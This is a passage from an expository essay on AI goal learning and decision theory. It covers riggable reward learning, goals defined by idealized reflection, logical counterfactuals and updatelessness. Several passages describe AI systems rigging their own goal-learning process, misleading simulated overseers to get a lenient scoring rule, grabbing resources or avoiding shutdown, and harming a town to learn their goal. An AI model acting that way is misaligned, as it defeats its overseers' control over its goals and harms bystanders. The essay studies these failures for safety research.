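The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is. The agent then learns about its goal only by learning which environment μ it is in:

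P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*), summing over possible environments.

The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's yields 1. Which definitions this way of learning meets depends on what the parents would answer.

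| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, "banker" or "doctor" at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| "Banker" or "doctor" at even odds, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. It would ask the mother even if doing so reduced its reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet asking the father is better under either reward function taken alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, which is certain to be worse under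 every reward function the agent might learn. Under any riggable process, the best policy would make such a sacrifice for some relabelling of the reward functions.

If the parents answer independently, the child can't improve its odds by choosing whom to ask. But if they disagree, its choice still determines its career, so the career doesn't depend on the environment alone. A chess example shows the harm this can do. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is to win with that side. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that it will play the same side but want its opponent to win. Whether or not it does this, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal. Armstrong's stricter 2015 condition rules this out because, given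 that the coin assigns white, the reversal is certain to change the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid containing both parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, the money still counted at half its value, so going straight to it was worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, compared with 0.7 for asking the nearer parent and fetching the stethoscope. By the correct reward function, the agent scored −0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to ask the mother before collecting the money. It scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 by the same reward function.

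Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by a hypothetical event. An agent can't change a reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, but if somebody will do so an hour from now, the agent can write in the envelope first. Suppose instead that the goal is the reward function people would have written in an hour's time if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what people would have written. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable in this way.

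The drawback of this remedy is that nobody will ever open the envelope, so the agent has to work out what people would have written. If a full description of them and their situation determines the answer, this is a logical question much like the one about a thousand years of reflection. Making a goal hypothetical therefore protects it from interference but makes it harder to observe. Assistance games avoid both problems by assuming that the person's preferences are fixed before the robot acts, but real people's preferences often aren't. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to get a great deal right beforehand.

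### Why a fixed computation looks immune

F will have the same output even if the system bribes the founders, burns the deed or rewires the calculator. Under the 2020 definitions, P(*R* | μ) is 1 for the same reward function in every environment, so no process could be less open to influence. This holds only if the designers have also fixed F's inputs. If the goal is F applied to "the founders as the scanner finds them", the system could change F's output by influencing the founders before the scan.

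The definitions also assume that the agent knows all the relevant probabilities, including P(*R* | μ). A system that hasn't run F doesn't know them, so it can't change F's output but may be able to influence its own estimate of that output. A stranger possibility arises if the people whose reflection F computes think about the system itself.

### When the computation contains the agent

Two things can depend on each other without physical contact. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with two identical deterministic programs that play a game once and can't communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

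Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its physical effects and holds everything else constant. If the other program cooperates with probability *p*, then cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so both programs defect and get 1. But the two run the same algorithm and can't act differently. A program that treats its decision as the output of this shared algorithm cooperates, because it gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein find the same structure without an exact copy, when an agent deals with programmers who can predict its choices with 90% accuracy.

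Christiano's 2012 definition allows this kind of link because the hypothetical people who choose the number U can simulate the AI. If they do, the AI's algorithm, A, is a subroutine of the computation that defines its goal. A reader of the essay objected that the AI might exploit this to make the people output a definition that is easy to maximize. The reader later considered this a strong argument against the whole approach, whatever kind of object the people output.

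For example, suppose the people are choosing between a demanding scoring rule, under which the best the AI can do in the real world is 0.6, and a lenient rule, under which it can get 1. Before deciding, they simulate the AI's algorithm, A, and ask it for advice. They will choose the demanding rule if A gives honest advice and the lenient one if A gives clever, misleading advice. The real AI will never meet these people, but it scores 1 if its algorithm would mislead them and 0.6 if it wouldn't. F's output depends on what A does when the people consult it, which is part of what the AI is deciding, even though no physical act changes that output.

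Nobody has a fully satisfactory theory of this dependence. A deterministic algorithm takes exactly one action, so "what F would output if A acted differently" describes something impossible. Soares and Fallenstein point out that conditional probabilities don't help, because a probability conditional on an event with probability zero is undefined. They describe attempts to define "logical counterfactuals", which would specify what follows if an algorithm had a different output, but find none that fully works.

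If designers tried to avoid the problem by giving the AI causal decision theory, so that it treated F's output as beyond its control, the AI would have no motivation to act, because Christiano's definition relies on the logical link to motivate it. U is a single number, and no physical act changes it. A strictly causal reasoner would conclude that every action leaves U the same, and would have no reason to prefer building hospitals to doing nothing.

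### Keeping the agent out or letting it in

One participant in the discussion replied that the AI doesn't control a program that takes no input from it. The program that prepares the definition should therefore be closed to the AI, which reverses the usual problem of keeping an AI inside a box. The people inside the program should also avoid running the AI, for the same reason they should avoid running any other unsafe AI. The AI has to be able to affect its score, but not the researchers who decide how to calculate it.

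For the charity, this would mean that F outputs a rule for scoring hospitals and schools, and that nobody in F consults A while writing it. The AI could then raise its score only through what it builds. This design seems safer, but it is hard to achieve fully. People who write a goal for an AI need to consider what the AI would do with it. If programmers who predict an agent with 90% accuracy have a logical link to it, then the hypothetical people could create a weaker link by reasoning carefully about the AI, without running it. To remove the link altogether, they would have to write the rule without thinking about the AI that will follow it, which is how badly specified goals arise.

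Christiano accepted the link and meant to use it. His hypothetical people can watch the AI reasoning about them and take this into account when they set U. In the example with the two scoring rules, suppose they set U to 0 whenever they catch A misleading them. If A can fool them with probability *q*, misleading advice is worth *q* and honest advice is worth 0.6, so the AI has a reason to be honest only if *q* is below 0.6. The link therefore gives the people control over the AI only if they are good enough at detecting manipulation. They would have unlimited time and computing power to prepare. Another participant suggested that they could keep the AI out as a precaution, and relax this once they understood enough theory to reason about the AI safely.

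The same participant's discussion also produced a picture of the arrangement as a trade. The AI can act in our world but cares only about the number that the hypothetical people enter, while they care about our world but can't act in it. If all goes well, the AI makes our world good and they enter a high number. But parties to a trade can also make threats. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives an example in which a researcher can perfectly predict an agent's behaviour and has a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the agent is sure to pay, so an agent known to refuse never receives the demand. An agent that follows causal decision theory pays, because the virus is already out when it decides.

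A LessWrong post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, claims that Christiano's approach has a further problem of this sort and reports that he agreed it was serious, but withholds the details. One commenter replied that blackmail could let a distant attacker take over any AI whose decisions respect logical links, not just one whose goal is defined by reflection, unless the designers had prepared for it. The commenter added that nobody yet knew how to describe an agent that was immune. Another commenter thought the hypothetical researchers could refuse to bargain with anyone until they understood bargaining well, but was more concerned that the AI itself might lose such a contest and in effect abandon the goal they were defining for it.

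### Steering an estimate by choosing which arguments to look for

Even if F never refers to the system, the system can influence what it believes about F. An ideal Bayesian can choose what to observe, but it can't expect the observation to move its belief in a chosen direction. A reasoner with limited computing power has no such guarantee when it thinks about a fixed computation.

Suppose the charity's system gives "F outputs 1" a probability of 0.5 and decides to search F's code for arguments that the output is 1. F is long and complicated, so the system is sure to find three such arguments, whatever F outputs. Each would multiply the odds by 1.5 if the system had found it by chance. If the system updates as though it had found all three by chance, the odds go from even to 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.77, a rise the system could have predicted before reading the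 code.

Dewey's rule then makes the search look attractive. After it, a hospital will seem worth 7.7, more than the 6 the system can get from clinics now. But the search provides no information about F, so a hospital is still worth only 5. By searching, the system loses 1 but calculates that it has gained 1.7. If one building were easier to get right than the other, as in the story of the founders and their letter, the system would also have a reason to prefer arguments for the easier one.

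A system can search for arguments on only one side without biasing its estimate. Suppose a search for a certain kind of argument succeeds with probability 0.8 if F outputs 1 and 0.4 if F outputs 0, the same numbers as for the ambulance. If the system updates correctly on both success and failure, its probability that F outputs 1 stays at 0.5 on average. It goes wrong only if it ignores how likely it was to find such arguments even if F outputs 0. To estimate that, it has to know what programs like F tend to contain when they output 0, which is another logical question it may not be able to answer.

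Logical induction offers some protection, because its current prices come to match its expected future prices. If one-sided searches kept raising prices from 50 cents to 77, a trader could buy before each search and sell after it, making 27 cents a share. Over a long series of questions, the trader would exploit the market unless the predictable rise disappeared. The trader can profit from resale without anyone learning what the programs output, so the protection extends even to questions about idealized reflection whose answers nobody will check.

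The guarantee doesn't make the prices accurate. A market can set the price of "F outputs 1" at 77 cents from the start and keep it there, leaving no drift for traders to profit from. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so a single jump from 50 to 77 cents on the day the charity chooses a building wouldn't violate it.

Logical induction also falls short of Armstrong's condition because the condition must hold for every action the agent could take, including every search it could make. Traders use price changes that actually occur, so they can correct the market's expectations about searches the system regularly carries out, but they get no such feedback about searches it considers and rejects. A system that plans its thinking by comparing possible searches depends on its expectations about both kinds, so it could keep avoiding a useful line of argument because of a mistaken forecast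 it never tests.

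## Acting and thinking while the answer is unknown

The charity's system has scanned the founders but has not run F, and it can either build now or think first. The value of computation is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it reasons further before choosing, ignoring any utility lost to the reasoning itself. The calculation has the same form as the one for the value of information.

If the scan found *d*1, a hospital is worth 8 and running F would raise this to 10, so running F is worth 2. If it found *d*2, the system's best option is worth 6 and running F is worth 4. The average value of running F is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. A system that has to commit before seeing the scan should therefore give up at most 2.6 units of expected utility to learn F's output afterwards.

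The AI system may not need to run F in full. Suppose it has the quick program that guesses F's output correctly 80% of the time, whichever output is correct.

| What the scan found | Choose now | After the quick program | After running F |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d*1 | 8 | 8.32 | 10 |
| *d*2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 7.4 | 8.22 | 10 |

After *d*1, the quick program adds only 0.32. If it outputs 1, the system builds the hospital, as it would have anyway, and if it outputs 0, the system becomes unsure enough to choose the clinics instead. After *d*2, the program adds 2. Now suppose running the quick program subtracts 0.5 from the value of the result and running F subtracts 3. After *d*2, the system should run only the quick program, because its best option is then worth at least 7.27, so running F as well could add at most 2.73, which is less than 3. After *d*1, the quick program doesn't seem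 worth running, since it adds less than 0.5, but its output can show whether F is worth running. If it outputs 0, which has probability 0.32, running F leaves the system with 10 − 3 = 7 instead of the 6 it would get from clinics. This raises the quick program's value to 0.32 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.64, so the system should run it.

### Choosing an algorithm instead of an act

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, build the cost of thinking into the decision itself. Their agent chooses an algorithm, formally a Turing machine, which reads an input and outputs an act. The agent's utility depends on the act and also on the algorithm's complexity, which might be its running time, its use of memory or the difficulty of finding it. The agent wants the algorithm *M* that maximizes

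Σ P(*s*, *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*, *M*(*s*, *t*), *C*(*M*, *s*, *t*)), summing over states *s* and inputs *t*,

where *M*(*s*, *t*) is the act that *M* outputs and *C* is its complexity.

In their main example, someone shows the agent a number and asks whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" pays $1. Suppose a reliable test would take $400 worth of the agent's time. If the agent thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, guessing earns $0 on average and testing earns $600 after subtracting the time, so it runs the test. If it is already 90% sure that the number isn't prime, answering at once earns $800 on average, so it skips the test. If the test costs more than $999 and the agent thinks both answers are equally likely, it should pass.

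The number is prime in every possible world or in none, and the running time of a test is also a mathematical fact. Halpern and Pass include "impossible" states, in which the agent's mistaken belief is true, so that the agent can be uncertain about either. The same approach let Hacking's bettor treat both outputs of F as possible.

It also matters whether the agent picks its algorithm before or after seeing the number. If it picks afterward, either a program that just prints "prime" or one that just prints "not prime" is correct and takes almost no computation, but the agent doesn't know which. Similarly, a one-line program can print F's output, and the charity's system could write that program immediately if it knew the output.

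Another of their examples shows that information can be valuable purely because it saves computation. A safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination is a string of 40 binary digits. The agent has time to try 2^20 of the 2^40 possible combinations, so its chance of success is about one in a million and the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If somebody tells it the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is sure to get the secret, even though those digits reveal nothing about the secret itself. Similarly, the charity's system might pay an engineer for a shortcut through F's code even if the engineer has no idea what F outputs.

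Halpern and Pass show that an agent that loses a little utility each time it processes a piece of evidence will eventually stop and ignore the rest, so early evidence affects its beliefs more than late evidence. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can receive the same evidence in the same order, stop at different places and reach opposite conclusions. Two AI systems could therefore study the same deed, each stop when further study no longer seemed worthwhile, and build different things.

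The model assumes that the agent already has probabilities for claims such as "this machine will halt within 10,000 steps", but Halpern and Pass point out that working these out takes computation too. They suggest letting the algorithms calculate probabilities and utilities as well as acts. But if an agent had to optimize every decision about how long to think, it would never start, so at some level it needs a rule it follows without deliberating. Logical induction doesn't supply one, since Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm doesn't "think about what to think about".

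### Refining the options

In the refinement that London and Mohseni study, the agent takes an act *A*, such as "put clinics in schools", and splits it into two more specific acts, *A*1 and *A*2. Before reflecting, it doesn't know what utilities *u*1 and *u*2 it will give them. Nor does it know *q*, the probability it will give to doing *A* in the first way if it does *A* at all. Their refinement reflection principle ties its present valuation to the expected result:

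U(*A*) = E[*q* × *u*1 + (1 − *q*) × *u*2].

An agent that breaks this rule expects thinking to make *A* look better, or worse, and hasn't yet adjusted its valuation to match.

London and Mohseni's theorem, that free refinement has strictly positive expected utility, follows from this principle if *A* is the agent's best act so far and *u*1 and *u*2 might differ. The larger of two numbers is at least their weighted average, and is above it if the numbers differ and both have some weight. The agent's present valuation is the expected average, but after refining, the agent can take the larger number. If each refinement also loses the agent some utility, and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should keep refining until the next expected gain is smaller than the loss.

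This theorem does not apply to computing F's output, because the system can't choose what F outputs. Suppose we split "build a hospital" into "build a hospital, and F outputs 1" and "build a hospital, and F outputs 0". After *d*1 these are worth 10 and 0, with a weighted average of 8, so the reflection principle holds and the theorem would give a value of 10. But if the system's only alternative were the clinics, running F would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, and if it had no alternative, running F would gain it nothing. Only the weaker rule that Good proved for free observations therefore applies to running F.

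London and Mohseni's agent may also revise its view of *A* as a whole while it reflects, and this revision resembles computing a fixed answer, but the guaranteed gain comes from the splitting.

Splitting can be a better use of time for an agent that has no realistic chance of computing its goal. London and Mohseni also show that, under mild conditions, refinement has some chance of revealing an act that beats the alternatives on two conflicting values at once, which removes the need to weigh them against each other. Suppose that the system, having found *d*2, realizes that it could build a hospital with a training college inside, worth 9 under U1 and 9 under U2. It gains 3 immediately, and the value of running F drops from 4 to 1. No theorem guarantees that such a building exists, but looking for one may take much less work than simulating a thousand years of reflection.

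### Hedging, waiting and gathering resources

The clinics are a hedge for a system that must build today. A system that can wait may prefer to delay the choice, for instance by buying land that would suit either a hospital or a school. Suppose each year of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5. After *d*1, waiting for F's output is worthwhile only if F finishes within four years, and after *d*2, only if it finishes within eight.

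If computing F would take 20 years on the charity's present computers, the system shouldn't wait in either case. But suppose it could spend 1 unit on faster machines that would compute F in two years. After *d*2, this plan is worth 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, compared with 6 for building now, so the system buys the machines before it builds anything.

Faster computers, money, electricity and not being switched off are useful whether the correct purpose is hospitals or schools. An agent that knows almost nothing about its goal can therefore still be confident that such things will help. This led one participant in the discussion of Christiano's 2012 essay to worry about AI systems whose goals are correct but so complicated that the systems work them out only late. The more uncertain such a system is at the start, the more it will tend to pursue general-purpose gains and sacrifice what it eventually finds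 it values. It might consume the world's resources to compute its goal, and if the goal's definition is complicated enough, it might never get past that phase. Coherent extrapolated volition could have this effect too.

The replies were partly reassuring. One participant pointed out that the system doesn't have to run the definition, only to reason about what the definition would output. Another argued that a system able to work out that taking over the world would serve its goal could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying things, and was more worried that a system with modest computing power would achieve nothing. Others thought that designers might avoid the problem by building in some understanding of human values from the start, or might need to confine the system until it had that understanding.

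Whether the second reply works depends on what the system learns first. Suppose that after *d*2 it can get F's output at once by cutting off a town's electricity for the winter, which gains it 4, but that the full version of its goal subtracts 50 if the founders would object on reflection. If the system gives their objecting a probability of *r*, it goes ahead when 50*r* is less than 4, or *r* is below 0.08. Anyone familiar with people would put *r* close to 1, but a system that had only a formal definition and a brain scan might put it much lower.

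Today's language models can predict roughly what people would object to, which makes this failure less likely, but rough knowledge protects less as the stakes grow. If the system were choosing the purpose of 10,000 buildings instead of one, F's output would be worth 40,000 to it, and it would cut off the electricity even if it were certain that the founders would object. This is the right trade by the goal's own standard if the goal does set the loss at 50, but if the designers made a mistake in the definition, the town suffers before anyone has seen what the definition implies.

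### A bet on a digit of π

In all these examples, before the system runs F, it prefers to act on the answer once it has it. Its preferences before and after running F can conflict when someone else's behaviour depends on a prediction of what the system will do.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* gives an example in which a reliable predictor works out a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. The original thought experiment, counterfactual mugging, uses a coin toss instead of a digit.

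| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd | Expected gain at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that hasn't calculated the digit would spend almost $4,950 to commit itself to paying. Once it has calculated that the digit is even, paying just loses it $100.

Handing the decision to a better-informed successor doesn't help. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an AI that can't calculate the digit writes a program that can, and the program deals with the predictor in the AI's place. Only whether the program pays when asked matters. Writing one that pays amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If both are equally likely, the AI should take that bet, so it writes a program that pays even if the program can calculate the digit as easily as 2 + 2.

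Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, explains the disagreement as a change in what the agent cares about. While the agent doesn't know the digit, it has to give weight to what happens in worlds where the digit is odd. Once it learns that the digit is even, it gives those worlds no weight. Its utility function hasn't changed, but it now trades off the effects of its actions differently, much as if it had a new one. The agent therefore has a reason to modify itself before it learns more, and designers who understood the original system may not understand the modified one.

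Even without this argument, learning F's output changes the goal the charity's system acts on. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* compares resolving logical uncertainty in general to resolving uncertainty about how the agent's utility is defined. Suppose a richer charity that can run F and predict the system offers it a deal. If F outputs 1, the richer charity will add a hospital worth 10 units, provided that the system would have given up 1 unit had F output 0. If both outputs are equally likely, the deal has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. For a system that has just learned that F outputs 0, the deal is only a loss of 1 unit.

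### Why a coin is easier than a digit

Updateless decision theory offers a remedy for the version with a coin. The agent chooses a policy at the start, which is a rule that pairs each possible observation with an act, and follows it whatever it observes. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such an agent loses nothing in ordinary problems, since its policy can be to act as an updating agent would. Demski and Garrabrant add that the approach makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation.

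With a coin this is easy, since the whole policy is "pay if asked". *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains why mathematics is harder. In the models where updateless decision theory works, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start, so it can write out the complete policy and its later selves can follow it without thinking. An agent that learns mathematics as it goes can't do this, so it has to hand control to a later self that is more capable and that it doesn't fully understand. The post compares this with people trying to direct an AI more powerful than they are.

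Benson-Tilsen's proposed solution is a "thin" logical prior, a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical claims that the agent can go on using to judge its policies however much it learns. It would have to meet four requirements:

- Calculating the prior more precisely must not bring in new logical facts. A prior has absorbed a fact once it gives less weight to worlds where the fact is false.
- The prior must contain enough information about the consequences of each policy for the agent to choose between policies.
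- The agent must still be able to benefit from later calculations.
- The prior must be thin instead of merely small. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to decide which programs to run. An agent like this is stable in a trivial sense, but its designers can say little about what it will do later.

The first two are hard to combine, because working out the consequences of a policy is itself a calculation. Benson-Tilsen asks how an agent can reason about its own thinking without doing that thinking. A logical inductor can't do this, because its traders calculate digits and move the prices. After that, the market can't be used to find the probabilities it would have given if the digit had come out differently. One commenter considered this hidden learning a problem even without predictors, since some traders might have aims of their own and deliberately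 predict badly to influence the agent. Benson-Tilsen also doubts whether a thin prior is quite the right thing to look for, because what would follow from a false mathematical claim may be partly a matter of human judgment, which mathematics can't settle.

### Does the bet make sense?

If the digit is odd, "what the agent would do if the digit were even" describes something impossible. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, the predictor finds the part of the agent's program that calculates the digit, replaces its result with the opposite one, and runs the rest. A program that pays only when the digit is odd fails this test, because it refuses to pay once the predictor has swapped the result.

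A reader asked whether the agent should also pay if the bet were about "0 is odd". The post's author replied that a distant digit of π is easier to isolate because it is independent of most of what a person knows. Whether 1 is even affects far more, so changing it would be hard, but the author trusted that the same method extends to such facts. The reader concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even. The answer depends on how the predictor constructs the impossible case, and an agent that knew the predictor's method would rewrite itself to suit that method. If bets like this count, no decision procedure is stable. The reader allowed one exception, where the predictor only checks what the agent does when told that the digit is even. This has a definite answer because the predictor can run the program on that input. This version is also the most realistic,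 and it still produces the conflict for an agent that believes what it is told.

### Attempts at a solution

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a September 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a useful test. An agent that kept its probability at 0.5 forever would pay the predictor, but it would also accept an ordinary bet on the digit without calculating it. A good design should pay the predictor but calculate the digit for the ordinary bet.

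The workshop's answer was for the agent to use its fixed prior to choose a program to run instead of an action, since the program can do the calculation when that is useful. The prior is a weighted set of theories, some of them inconsistent, such as standard arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of π is even". The agent generates random valid proofs in these theories. To estimate the utility of running program B, it takes the proofs that derive a utility from the assumption that it runs B, and calculates what fraction of them derive each utility. The method passes the test if the prior is suitable, but it doesn't determine which theories to include or how to weight them.

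In December 2017, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposed a simpler method based on logical induction. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy. The policy can use the prices the inductor reaches after running longer. This agent pays the predictor as long as the digit was too hard to calculate in the early stage.

The post calls this "a dirty trick", because somebody has to decide when to freeze the early prices and no principle determines the right time. If the agent freezes them too late, they already reflect the digit, and if it freezes them too early, they are poor estimates. In the invented market for F, an agent that froze them on day 1 would judge every policy using a price of 50 cents, set before any trader had noticed that eight in ten of the early programs output 1. This method makes an agent only partly updateless, and *Doubts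 about Updatelessness* reports growing doubt that an agent can be fully updateless.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024) argues that the difficulty is fundamental. Learning and acting on any mathematical fact helps an agent with ordinary problems but can weaken its position against those who predict it. The agent can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it can learn a fact and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. The post's author agreed, but replied that the earlier self must still decide which actions may depend on which facts while knowing very little. Two such agents in a dispute might each commit early to an aggressive policy, expecting the other to give way, and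 end up in a conflict that both wanted to avoid.

Another commenter proposed drawing the line between the two kinds of uncertainty, so that the agent would update on its own calculations but not on its observations. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose bets on digits of π, but the commenter expected such bets to be rare. The author answered that bargaining between advanced systems may often have the same structure as the bet, and that no sharp line separates calculations from observations. The second claim seems overstated for a digit of π or a sealed letter, which are easy to classify. It is more convincing for cases like a calculator's display, where the agent learns a logical fact by looking.

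*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, from August 2024, describes a case that makes full updatelessness look less attractive. The predictor returns every week, always with the same digit, and asks for another $100. An agent that sticks to its original probabilities pays every time, and after two years it has given away more than $10,000 for the sake of a world it knows is impossible. The post suggests that an agent should eventually act on what it has learned, but slowly enough to do well when the predictor uses a new digit or coin each time. It also notes that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would choose to remain one.

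One of the post's suggestions is that the agent should be unsure which prior is correct and update on that question, even if it doesn't update on the digit. Another is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain between hypotheses, so that the agent accepts some losses if the digit is even in order to gain if it is odd, but not an endless series of losses. The post leaves both as open problems.

In 2026 Levine still offers logical induction as one way for a limited agent to treat claims it hasn't yet proved or disproved, such as whether an opponent's program will cooperate. Logical induction gives the charity's system usable probabilities while F is unfinished. But a logical inductor gives no lasting weight to the output that F turns out not to have, so a system that relied on one would still agree to the richer charity's deal beforehand and want to back out once it learned that F outputs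 0.
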